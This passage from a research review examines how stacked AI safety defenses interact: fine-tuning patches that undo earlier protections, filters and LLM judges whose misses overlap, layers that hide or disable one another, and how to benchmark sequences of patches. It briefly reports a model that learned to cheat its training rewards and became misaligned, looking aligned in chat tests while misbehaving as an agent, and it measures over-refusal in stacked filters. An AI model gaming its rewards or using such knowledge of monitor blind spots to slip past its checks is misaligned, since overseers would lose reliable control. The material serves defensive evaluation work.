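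One correct prediction was that fine-tuning a model to remove backdoors would undo an earlier backdoor watermark. On a set of clothing images, the share of watermarked images that the model recognized fell from 99.9 to 10.2 percent, about the rate for a model without a watermark.

Duddu and colleagues first checked Def\Con's predictions against eight combinations from earlier studies, and seven were right. They then trained 30 new combinations five times each on two sets of images, one of clothing and one of faces. Def\Con predicted 27 correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 81 percent (the average of its accuracy on compatible pairs and on conflicting ones). When they adjusted the defenses' settings without changing Def\Con's procedure, one of the three unpredicted conflicts disappeared, which raised the figure to the 86 percent given earlier.

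Def\Con's errors were all missed conflicts, which the average doesn't show. It recognized all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicts, or five of seven after the adjustment. A provider would probably prefer false alarms, since running an extra test is less harmful than losing a protection.

One of the conflicts Def\Con missed points to a gap in its procedure. Adversarial training had given the clothing classifier 77 percent accuracy on deliberately altered images, but pruning the model afterward to remove backdoors reduced this to 46 percent. On altered face images, accuracy fell from 37 percent to zero. Def\Con predicted no conflict because the defenses act in different stages and adversarial training doesn't rely on a risk. The procedure checks for global changes by the later defense only when both defenses act in the same stage, although pruning alters the weights whenever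 it happens.

A more basic problem with language models is that Def\Con would predict a conflict between any two defenses that use fine-tuning. Duddu and colleagues place fine-tuning in the training stage, so both defenses act in the same stage, and the later one always changes the model. Five of the six defenses in ConflictEval are forms of fine-tuning (the exception is task-vector editing), yet only about 40 percent of all ConflictEval pairs were conflicts. A procedure that gives the same answer for every pair can't help a provider choose between them. Duddu and colleagues also left out the ten pairs in which both defenses act during training, so their accuracy figures don't cover the case that matters most here.

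For three or more defenses, Def\Con checks each pair and predicts a conflict if it finds one in any pair. Duddu and colleagues tried five sets of three that Def\Con predicted were compatible, and all five worked. Pairwise checks could still miss damage that builds up gradually, as with the two patches whose damage was 0.02 each alone and 0.08 together.

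## Filters and monitors added around the model

A runtime layer, such as a filter or monitor, doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't damage or remove what the model learned in training. This makes such layers attractive as quick fixes, but adding one can still worsen the overall system that customers use.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual reason for having several layers: no single safety technique is reliable enough alone. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on different requests.

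### When filters miss the same requests

Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of requests get past both (0.10 × 0.10). If they miss exactly the same requests, 10 percent get past both and the second filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

P = p1p2 + ρ√[p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)]

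P is the share that both filters miss, p1 and p2 are their separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If two filters each miss 10 percent, P = 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so 5.5 percent gets through both when the correlation is 0.5.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent. Both missed the same 5.2 percent, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their misses were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Combining one of the judges with a set of 174 fixed text patterns worked better. The patterns alone missed 13.4 percent, but the combination missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independent misses.

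It is tempting to conclude that the judges overlap because language models think alike, but some requests may simply be hard for any filter. Suppose two filters each miss 3 percent of easy requests and 73 percent of hard ones, and one request in ten is hard. Each filter then misses 10 percent overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, they miss 5.4 percent together:

0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.73² = 0.054

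Yang could not separate the two explanations. Difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 percent of the judges' correlation, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss.

A filter's score when tested alone was also a poor guide to what it added to other filters. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern set's misses from 13.9 to 11.1 percent (counting a referral to a human as a miss), but caught nothing that had got past any group of three of the four judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of the dangerous actions when used alone, but caught two or three that had got past each group of three judges.

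The good result for patterns may not hold on new material. Engineers had tuned the patterns on part of the test data, and the patterns missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in a collection from outside the project. On another outside collection, the patterns and the judges all missed most of the dangerous actions, and the overlap in their misses was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. The experiment also didn't include attackers who adapted to the filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that layered safeguards were weaker against attackers than would be expected from each layer's separate score.

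*Gandalf the Red* reports data from an online game in which people tried to make a chatbot reveal a password. The game had three main defenses: a check for forbidden words, a second call to the same model to judge the exchange, and a long system prompt. The researchers replayed the last prompt from each session against each of the three. Only 14.5 percent of these attacks were stopped by every defense, but 87 percent were stopped by at least one. Three independent defenses that each stopped half the attacks would give similar figures, 12.5 and 87.5 percent.

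The selection of attacks probably exaggerates how different the defenses are. Many of the prompts came from sessions the player had won, so those prompts had already beaten one of the defenses. The researchers also excluded attacks that a short system prompt could stop, and all three defenses would probably have stopped many of those.

### Harmless requests refused by each layer in turn

Four layers that each refuse 2 percent of harmless requests refuse about 7.8 percent together if their refusals are independent (1 − 0.98⁴). The total is 2 percent if they all refuse the same requests and 8 percent if no two refuse the same request. Overlap between layers therefore reduces the number of harmless requests refused, but it also reduces the number of attacks caught. A provider that chooses filters because they catch different attacks may find that they also refuse different harmless requests.

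The researchers behind *Gandalf the Red* measured this cost with 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 borderline ones, such as a question about how to protect a password. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused:

| Defense | GPT-3.5, ordinary | GPT-4, ordinary | GPT-3.5, borderline | GPT-4, borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word check | 8.7 | 3.4 | 28.0 | 26.3 |
| Second model call | 6.5 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
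| Long system prompt | 5.6 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| All three | 11.0 | 1.9 | 42.0 | 26.3 |

If the defenses had refused prompts independently, the full stack would have refused about 19 percent of ordinary prompts on GPT-3.5. It refused 11 percent, so the defenses refused many of the same prompts. On GPT-4, the full stack refused fewer ordinary prompts than the word check alone. This may be due to chance or to the shorter system prompt used when the word check was tested alone.

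Counting refusals misses some of the ways a defense can make a model less useful. With the long system prompt, GPT-4 refused almost no ordinary prompts, but its median answer was about 15 percent shorter than without any defense.

A provider can reduce refusals by blocking a request only when more than one defense flags it. Blocking when any of the three defenses flagged a prompt let 62 percent of the borderline prompts through. Requiring all three flags let 99 percent through but stopped only about 15 percent of attacks. When the researchers weighted security and usability equally, the best rule scored 0.79, compared with 0.75 for blocking on any flag and 0.57 for requiring all three.

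Refusals also accumulate over a conversation. Ending a session after three alarms stopped 75 percent of the attacks that had got past all three defenses. A harmless user who sends ten prompts, each with an independent 2 percent chance of an alarm, has less than a 0.1 percent chance of losing the session. If all ten prompts resemble the borderline ones, with a 26.3 percent chance each, the chance of losing the session rises to about 51 percent.

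Some stacks refuse prompts that would not be refused with any one of their layers alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers around Vicuna and sent it 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When they tested the layers one at a time, at least one layer led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that were not refused in any of the single-layer tests.

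Two of the layers changed the model's answers rather than just blocking requests. One was a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and the other had the model answer several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and took a vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between such layers. They estimate that the layers would have produced 81 refusals if they had acted independently, but this estimate counts the eight refusals Vicuna made without any defense again for every layer. Counting those eight only once gives about 68, so the full stack refused far more often than independence would predict.

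Engineers can limit accumulated refusals by setting one budget for the whole stack. To keep total refusals of harmless requests within 2 percent, each of four independent layers could refuse only about 0.5 percent, and would then miss more dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models, combines a separate classifier with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. The researchers set every system they compared to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. At the same refusal rate, the combination was more robust and cost less to run.

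A cascade also keeps every layer's refusals from adding up. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe screens requests first, and a language model that uses more compute checks only those whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. If 5 percent of harmless requests reach the language model and it refuses 2 percent of those, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall refusal rate for harmless requests. The drawback is that the language model never checks a dangerous request that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

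### How one layer can hide or disable another

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* covers five of the ten threats on a list from OWASP, a software security project, using 17 scripted attacks called probes. Each piece of evidence that an attack worked counts as a finding, and one probe can produce several findings because the scanner tries it at several addresses.

| Threat | Probes | No defenses | Refusal filter only | Usage limits only | Full stack |
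|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The configuration with usage limits has no refusal filter, so the totals of 40, 25, 6 and 0 do not show the effect of adding one layer after another. The usage limits cap answer length, permit only one model and allow at most five requests per second. The full stack combines the refusal filter and the usage limits with access control for tools and a filter that removes credentials and personal data.

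The usage limits removed 34 findings but were meant to remove only the 10 for excessive use. The other 24 disappeared largely because the rate limit cut off the scanner for sending requests too quickly. If a provider raised the limit for large customers, the leaks and jailbreaks would be exposed again, even though the provider had not changed the model or any defense meant to stop them.

A second experiment used 60 attack templates and five rewordings of each, sent slowly enough to stay under the rate limit. The refusal filter blocked 10 percent of the originals and 2 percent of the rewordings. The full stack did no better, because its other defenses didn't block this kind of request. In an earlier, faster run, the configurations with a rate limit had appeared to block at least 98 percent. The zero findings for the full stack therefore show that it stopped 17 fixed probes sent in quick succession,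 but they are weak evidence that it would stop attacks worded differently or sent at a different speed.

One layer can also stop another from working at all. *The Price of Safety* (2026) wrapped four defenses around an AI agent's memory. One of them, which reordered search results, could no longer reach the memory and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the problem before their reported runs. They warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

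### When the model changes behind its filter

A filter that reads only the user's request works the same way whichever model is behind it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, each of the three such filters blocked the same share of requests with Vicuna as with Llama 2. A probe that read an early layer of the model blocked 21 percent of plainly harmful requests on Vicuna and 44 percent on Llama 2, even though the researchers had retrained it for Llama 2. A patch would probably change a model much less than replacing Vicuna with Llama 2 does, but a provider would still have to retest the probe.

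A patch could stop a probe from detecting a harmful request. Suppose the model represents the request as the two numbers (0.8, 0.3), and the probe raises an alarm when the first number exceeds 0.5. If an unlearning step changes the representation to (0.4, 0.75), the probe no longer raises an alarm, even though the model may still distinguish the request from harmless ones.

Filters on the model's answers have a similar weakness, because engineers may have tuned them to the way an older model writes. For example, safety training lowered the small Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 65 to 47 percent, and unlearning then raised it to 51 percent. If a filter missed one harmful answer in ten, harmful answers would reach the user on 6.5, 4.7 and 5.1 percent of prompts at these three stages. But if unlearning also changed the model's wording so that the filter missed two in ten, the last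 figure would be 10.2 percent, which is higher than the 6.5 percent for the undefended model.

Even a filter that keeps working makes a regression harder to detect. In the first case, the Relative Regression Rate is 0.22 with or without the filter, because the filter reduces all three risks in the same proportion. But by the usual statistical standard, a tester would need about 1,200 prompts per version to distinguish 47 from 51 percent without the filter, and about 22,000 to distinguish 4.7 from 5.1 percent with it. Testers therefore need far fewer prompts to detect damage to the model's own refusals if they switch the filter off, although only a test of the full system shows what reaches users.

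A company that uses another provider's model as a filter could have that filter replaced without noticing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had responded.

### Order and retraining

If every layer only blocks requests, and a block by any one layer is enough to reject a request, their order affects how much computation they use but not the final decision. Order can change the decision when a layer rewrites text. Suppose one layer removes personal names from requests and another blocks requests containing the name of the man who asked for deletion. If the names are removed first, the second layer no longer blocks those requests. Two rewriting layers can also give different results when their order is reversed, as two rounds of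 training can, but engineers can restore the original order of the layers without retraining anything.

Adding a filter or monitor doesn't change the model's weights, so the explanations based on curvature and opposing updates don't apply, and engineers don't need frozen layers or replay to protect those weights. The explanations do apply when engineers retrain a filter that is itself a neural network. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which researchers reduced false alarms by adding harmless topics that an earlier version had blocked too often and then retraining. If engineers trained the old filter further on those topics alone, it might stop blocking some dangerous requests.

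Retraining on the old and new examples together is a form of joint training and may help with both goals. In the same paper, including training data on harmless topics improved the classifiers' robustness to attack by more than 40 percent. A filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so a provider can more easily retrain it from scratch on all its data each time.

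## What a benchmark for sequences would have to measure

A benchmark for sequences has to measure every risk at every checkpoint, because a patch can damage a protection added several steps earlier or worsen a risk that no patch has targeted yet. The table below describes an invented model that receives three patches, the first against harmful answers (risk A), the second against leaked text (risk B) and the third against stereotyping (risk C).

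| Checkpoint | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0, before any patch | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| M1, after the patch for A | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| M2, after the patch for B | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| M3, after the patch for C | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The first patch lowers risk A by 0.40. The two later patches each raise it by 0.06, which is 15 percent of that gain. If the company lets a patch reverse up to 20 percent of an earlier gain, both pass, but together they reverse 30 percent. Seven such patches could each pass and still raise the risk to 0.62 (0.20 + 7 × 0.06), above the 0.60 it started at. The limit therefore has to apply to the total loss since M1 as well as to each step.

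Risk C rises from 0.30 to 0.33 before the third patch. The Relative Regression Rate (RRR) can't measure this rise, because no defense has lowered risk C yet, so there is no gain to divide by. A tester who scores only the risks already patched would miss it too.

### Backward transfer

Researchers in continual learning already use a table like this one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, train a network on T tasks in turn and test it on all of them after each. If Rᵢ,ⱼ is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, their backward-transfer score is

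BWT = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ (R_T,ᵢ − Rᵢ,ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to T − 1

For each task except the last, the formula takes the accuracy at the end of the sequence and subtracts the accuracy just after the network learned that task. A negative average means forgetting. With risk in place of accuracy the sign turns round, so a positive score means lost protection. For the invented model,

BWT = [(0.32 − 0.20) + (0.14 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.08

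The average is a convenient summary but a poor rule for deciding whether to accept a patch. If the third patch had lowered risk B from 0.10 to zero, the score would be only 0.01, although the model would still have lost 30 percent of its protection against harmful answers. A benchmark should therefore publish the average, the largest single regression, and the whole table. The table should include the row for M0 because the RRR uses it, although the backward-transfer formula doesn't.

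Backward transfer also leaves out changes in the middle of a sequence. Suppose the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.20 to 0.40 after one patch and returns to 0.20 after the next. The score is zero, but the public used the worse model in between. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware classification, averages the change over all later checkpoints instead of using only the last, which gives 0.10 here. A benchmark could also weight each checkpoint by how long it was in use.

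### Final scores, and what a defense loses by coming later

A second defense can leave the first one intact simply because the second has almost no effect. The September results of Meng and colleagues include an example on Qwen2.5-7B. The unlearning method NPO lowered the leakage score from 0.837 to 0.031 when applied to the undefended model, but only from 0.817 to 0.815 when applied after DPO safety training.

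| Order | Final harmful answers | Final leakage | RRR of the first defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, then NPO | 0.545 | 0.815 | −0.064 |
| NPO, then DPO | 0.437 | 0.031 | 0.0004 |

Under the study's definitions, NPO then DPO is one of the 57 conflicts because leakage rose by 0.0003, while DPO then NPO is not a conflict because harmful answers fell slightly. Yet NPO then DPO produces the safer model on both risks, by a wide margin on leakage. The other unlearning method, RMU, did nearly as badly after DPO on this model (0.817 to 0.805), so bad luck in one training run probably doesn't explain the result, though a fault in the setup might.

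Two requirements follow. The benchmark has to report final scores for both orders, and it has to compare each later defense with the same defense applied alone. Continual learning has a formula for the second comparison as well. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) takes the accuracy on each task just after the network learns it and subtracts the accuracy of a separate model trained only on that task. For a second defense, the equivalent in risk is

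S2(M2) − S2(D2(M0)) = 0.815 − 0.031 = 0.784

This is the shortfall suggested earlier for comparing defenses, and here it is very large. The paper calls the average of this shortfall over tasks "forward transfer." Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the same term for the accuracy on a task before the network trains on it, so a benchmark would have to specify which definition it uses.

The shortfall also suggests a better test of whether a patch succeeded. Any positive gain currently counts as success, including NPO's 0.002. A benchmark could instead require a later defense to achieve, for example, at least half the gain it achieves when applied alone.

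### Longer sequences and repeated patches for one risk

Pairs of interventions can't show whether damage levels off or keeps growing. In the invented example, the loss on risk A is the same at each step. The loss could also shrink, if the second patch had already disturbed what was easy to disturb, or grow, as the curvature argument implies for steps in the same direction. Telling these cases apart takes at least two patches after the defense under study, and preferably four or five.

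ConflictEval also leaves out pairs of defenses for the same risk, although providers often fix one jailbreak after another. Suppose one patch lowers the rate of harmful answers to role-play prompts from 0.40 to 0.05. A second patch then lowers the rate for translated prompts from 0.50 to 0.10 but raises the role-play rate to 0.15. With equal numbers of each prompt, the second patch lowers the overall rate from 0.275 to 0.125, so it looks like a success even though three times as many role-play prompts now work. For patches that share a risk, the table therefore needs a separate column for each type of attack.

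### Two baselines

Training on all the goals together shows whether the goals themselves are incompatible. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 digit-recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After training on the tasks in turn, with five passes through each, the network had an average accuracy of 0.43 and a backward transfer of −0.40. Training on the same data in shuffled order raised the average accuracy to 0.89. One network could do all 20 tasks, so the sequence caused the lower accuracy.

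Backward transfer can understate the harm from sequential training. With a single pass, the network scored 0.53 when trained on the tasks in sequence and 0.83 when trained on shuffled data, but backward transfer was only −0.08. Most of the shortfall came from learning the tasks less well in the first place, which no measure of forgetting can detect.

The second baseline is an update of the same size with no safety aim. Kaplan (2026) used a similar control in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and found that harmful advice changed their behavior far more than correct advice did. Without the models trained on correct advice, he couldn't have attributed the shift to the harmful content rather than to further training in general. For the harmless-text control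 suggested earlier, matching the number of training steps isn't quite enough, because two losses can move the weights by very different distances in the same number of steps. Experimenters should instead stop the control run when its total change in the weights is about the same as the safety update's.

### Refusals, capability and fresh attacks

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test that measures only harmful answers. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tracked harm across eight model releases, counted refusals in the lowest category of harm. Claude models refused most often, which contributed to their low harm scores. A later version that refused less could look more harmful even if the answers it did give had not changed in quality. Each checkpoint therefore also needs a score on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

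The benchmark would also have to measure capability, because a patch that makes a model less capable may lower measured risk without improving its judgment. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested whether models would, for example, translate harmful text that a user supplied. Among three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, those with better general performance were also riskier. General knowledge tests such as MMLU are a weak check on the protections themselves, as Kolbeinsson and colleagues showed, so a capability score has to accompany the risk scores and can't replace them.

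Attacks that worked on one checkpoint can fail after the weights change, even if the new model is no safer. Suppose testers search for wordings that break M1 and succeed on 30 of 100 harmful goals. They replay those wordings against M2, and only 12 still work. M2 looks much safer, but a new search against M2 might succeed on 45. The original wordings were fitted to M1, and almost any change to the weights would have made some of them fail. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes the underlying problem in classifiers, where an updated model can be vulnerable to attack on individual inputs that the old model handled safely. A benchmark should report both the replay and the new search. The new search must have the same budget at each checkpoint, since Luo and Han's results showed how much extra attempts alone can raise the success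 rate.

### Filters, prompts and reasoning settings

If a provider changes the weights and a filter on the same day, a before-and-after test can't separate their effects. Testing all four combinations of old and new weights with the old and new filter would. Each row of the table should therefore name the version of every part (weights, system prompt and filters), not just the checkpoint. One further row per checkpoint, measured with all filters off, would show any damage to the model that the filters hide.

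The row should also record how much the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan found that Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning on, gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until more than three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave answers that shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a provider that tested only the default setting could miss a regression that affects some of them. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately with bad advice, and nobody has shown that a safety patch does the same, but testing both settings only requires generating more answers.

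*Enmo Safety* (2026) gives a small example of patching a runtime layer in a controlled sequence. A program proposed changes to the instructions around Claude Haiku 4.5 and scored each new version for unsafe behavior and for refusals of harmless tasks. The acceptance rule let through two of eight candidate versions. The first cut harmless refusals from 33.3 to 26.7 percent and left unsafe behavior at 1.1 percent, and the second lowered unsafe behavior to zero without adding refusals. Scoring both measures at every step is the right design, but the test set had only 90 items, so the fall from 1.1 percent to zero was a change in one answer. The rule rejected two other versions for unsafe rates of 2.2 and 3.3 percent, or two and three answers.

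### The smallest regression a test can detect

With n prompts and a true rate p, the standard error of a measured rate is √[p(1 − p)/n]. For the 404 dangerous prompts of ConflictEval and a rate of 50 percent, this is

√(0.25/404) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. Comparing two checkpoints on separate sets of 404 prompts raises the standard error to about 3.5 points, and a difference has to reach about 6.9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual standard. Many of the regressions in ConflictEval are smaller than that.

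Using the same prompts for both checkpoints helps, because most prompts are about equally hard for both versions. Let u be the share of prompts that turn from safe to unsafe and s the share that turn from unsafe to safe. The standard error of the change is then

√{[u + s − (u − s)²] / n}

If 8 percent of the prompts became unsafe and 2 percent became safe in the invented example's rise from 0.20 to 0.26, pairing would reduce the standard error from 3.0 points to 1.5. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, testers would need about 770 prompts per version without pairing and 210 with it. Pairing helps less when more prompts change in both directions. If 18 percent became unsafe and 12 percent became safe, the net rise would be the same, but testers would need about 650 prompts even with pairing.

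Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Averaging several answers per question reduces only prediction noise. On a coding test with 164 problems and an accuracy near 50 percent, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Meng and colleagues' three rounds produced 1,212 answers to only 404 prompts, so the answers aren't all independent, and the standard error has to account for that. Kaplan, who used six rewordings of each question, did so by resampling whole questions when he estimated the error.

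Researchers have little excuse for leaving these calculations out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing differences question by question when comparing two models, and *evalci* (2026), a free software library, runs such paired tests on a table of individual results. It also handles multiple comparisons, which is important here because testing 144 pairs at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about seven false alarms on average even if no defense affected any other.

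Using more prompts can't remove the noise from training. If repeating the same two defenses with new random seeds makes the final rate vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, one run per pair leaves a standard error of at least 4 points, regardless of the number of prompts. Averaging five runs reduces it to about 1.8. Kaplan's null test compares two independent sets of answers from the same model, and the difference should be close to zero. A benchmark for sequences could add a second null test that compares two copies of M1 trained with different seeds, to check for training noise.

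Kaplan also asks for a bound whenever a test finds no change. Suppose a paired test on 404 prompts finds a rise of 1 point with a standard error of 1.5. The rise isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a rise of about 4 points, so reporting "no regression detected" would be misleading. Reporting that any regression is probably below 4 points would let a provider decide whether that is good enough.

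The judge needs to stay the same as well. A language model that marks answers as harmful or safe will have biases, and Kaplan argues that most of them cancel when the same judge marks both versions. If the testers replace the judge between M1 and M2, the biases no longer cancel and can look like a regression, so the testers would have to mark the stored M1 answers again with the new judge. A similar problem arose in *Enmo Safety* when a platform error lost one test item. The acceptance rule treated 1 unsafe answer in 89 as worse than 1 in 90 and rejected the new version. The developers then changed the rule to compare only items scored under both versions.

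### Prompts that flip from safe to unsafe

An unchanged average can hide many individual changes. If a patch makes 40 of 404 prompts safe and another 40 unsafe, the share of harmful answers stays exactly the same. People who study updates to machine-learning models call an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. According to Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, the measure comes from a 2021 paper by Yan and colleagues, who counted

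negative flip rate = (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all inputs)

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) instead divide by the number of inputs that the old model got right. For safety, this would be the number of prompts that the old model answered safely. In the invented example, M1 answers 323 of 404 prompts safely, and the second patch makes 32 of those answers unsafe. The rate is 7.9 percent of all 404 prompts but 9.9 percent of the 323 answered safely, so a benchmark has to state which denominator it uses.

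In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) shows that average accuracy can hide changes on individual questions. He gave 2,000 exam questions to successive versions of small Llama and Qwen models, ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if the difference exceeded the noise in the answers. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but 11.0 percent of the questions improved and 10.3 percent got worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3 percent better and 12.7 percent worse, though the number that got worse could be due to chance. The questions tested knowledge, so the results can't be used to estimate how refusals change.

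He also found that one answer per question is a bad way to identify flips. When each Llama version gave only its single most likely answer, a quarter of the apparent flips were noise, and the method missed 42 percent of the reliable changes. For example, if the chance of a harmful answer rises from 5 to 40 percent, the method can miss the change because the most likely answer is still a refusal. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question would be enough for fairly reliable item scores.

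*FlipGuard* (2024) studies negative flips after preference training with methods such as DPO. A negative flip is a loss on the task the update was meant to improve, so the paper distinguishes it from the "alignment tax", a loss on standard knowledge and reasoning tests. Negative flips are another instance of the case of two patches for one risk, examined at the level of individual prompts.

Testers would save effort if they could predict which prompts will flip. Sheng and Lu looked for such a signal in updates to open models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and coding. The new model's confidence in its answer predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best across all tasks or all updates, so testers still have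 to run the prompts.

When programmers fix a bug, they keep the test that exposed it and run it on every later version. A provider could do the same with each prompt that led to a patch. These prompts would be too few and too unusual for estimating a rate, but a flip on one of them would mean that a known fault had returned.

A benchmark should also examine prompts that get unsafe responses both before and after a patch. Echterhoff and colleagues argue for measuring changes between two wrong answers, because users adapt to a model's mistakes. In safety, these changes matter because a vague harmful answer may turn into working instructions, which is more severe but leaves the number of unsafe responses the same. A judge that grades harm on a scale would record the difference.

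### Choosing which sequences to run

Running every order of six defenses would take 1,956 training runs per model, so a benchmark has to sample. With 36 runs it could cover all 30 ordered pairs, including those for the same risk (6 first steps and 30 second steps). It could instead spend the same 36 runs on six sequences of full length. A design from clinical trials, the Williams square, arranges them so that each defense appears once in each position and directly follows each other defense exactly once. Number the defenses 1 to 6 and start with

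1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4

The other five sequences come from repeatedly adding 1 to every number, with 6 wrapping around to 1, so the second is 2, 3, 1, 4, 6, 5.

Pairs are better for identifying which defense causes a regression, while full sequences are better for measuring how damage accumulates. The two designs complement each other because a given pair occurs in the Williams square at only one depth and after only one history. Together they require 60 runs per model, or 300 with five repetitions, because the pairs already cover the first two steps of each full sequence.

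Testers could reduce the work by running each pair once, then repeating the pairs that exceed a preset limit and a random sample of those that passed. If they repeated only the bad results, the largest regressions would tend to shrink because they are partly bad luck, and the testers wouldn't learn how many conflicts the first round had missed. They could limit the search for new attacks, probably the score that takes the most work, to the last checkpoint and any step that looks suspicious.

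A benchmark also needs realistic sequences, and a random order of six academic methods may not resemble anything a provider has done. Providers could help by publishing patch histories, which needn't reveal training data. Each entry could give the date of a change, the risk it targeted, the part that changed (weights, prompt, filter or routing) and its rough size. If most entries were changes to filters and prompts, as in the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, most steps in the benchmark should be too.

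Outsiders can reconstruct a little of this by testing public versions as they appear. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models try to persuade people of harmful things, including three successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, May and June 2025. The rates of attempts and refusals fluctuated clearly between versions. The researchers told Google about their findings, and the June version made about 50 percentage points fewer attempts on some of the most extreme topics. But Google withdrew earlier versions as it released new ones, which would prevent outsiders from running later tests on them. Providers could solve this by keeping old checkpoints and running new tests on them, as OpenAI did with its mental health test.

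### Two objections

Results on small open models may not carry over to commercial ones, although there is some evidence of stability within a model family. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance varied less within families than between them, even across several generations and sizes. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the over-refusal rate rose only from 6.6 to 8.6 percent. But a family's refusal rate can be stable while its response to a patch varies. In Cacioli's data, the questions that changed for Llama were almost unrelated to those that changed for Qwen (a correlation of 0.11), and in ConflictEval the same pair of defenses could conflict on one model and cooperate on another.

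So a conflict rate measured on 7-billion-parameter models poorly predicts the rate in a frontier model. Small models are still useful for finding kinds of failure, testing remedies such as replay, and working out how many prompts and runs a reliable result needs. The specification doesn't depend on model size, so a provider can fill in the same table for its own model, and only the provider has the checkpoints to do so.

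The other objection is that developers could tune their models to a public benchmark. If they mixed the test prompts into the training for each patch, the regression would disappear only on those prompts. Something similar has happened without developers intending to game a test. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on its training rewards and became broadly misaligned. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

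Keeping the prompts secret helps until they leak, and testers can also replace them regularly. If the old checkpoint still exists, they can preserve the pairing between versions by giving the new prompts to both. They can also draw the sequences at random after a developer has submitted a defense, so that the developer can't prepare it for one particular successor. The benchmark should still encourage developers to tune a defense to survive whatever comes next, as long as it survives on prompts they haven't seen.

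### How existing frameworks compare

The table sets four frameworks against these requirements. For ShieldBench, a dash marks an item that its abstract doesn't mention.

| Requirement | ConflictEval | Composable Interventions | CrossRiskEval | ShieldBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks or goals scored | The two that the defenses target | The goals of all the changes | Nine risks | Harmful prompts |
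| A second safety defense | Yes | No, edits or compression | No | – |
| Both orders | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Sequences longer than two | No | One set of three | No | – |
| Two patches for one risk | No | No | No | – |
| Final scores and share of gain lost | Both | Final scores | Relative change only | – |
| Joint training as a baseline | No | No | No | – |
| Equally large neutral update | No | No | No | – |
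| Repeated training runs | No | For edits only | No | – |
| Over-refusal and capability | Capability | Capability | Over-refusal | – |
| Fresh attacks after each patch | No | No | No | – |
| Runtime layers | No | No | No | No, weight edits |
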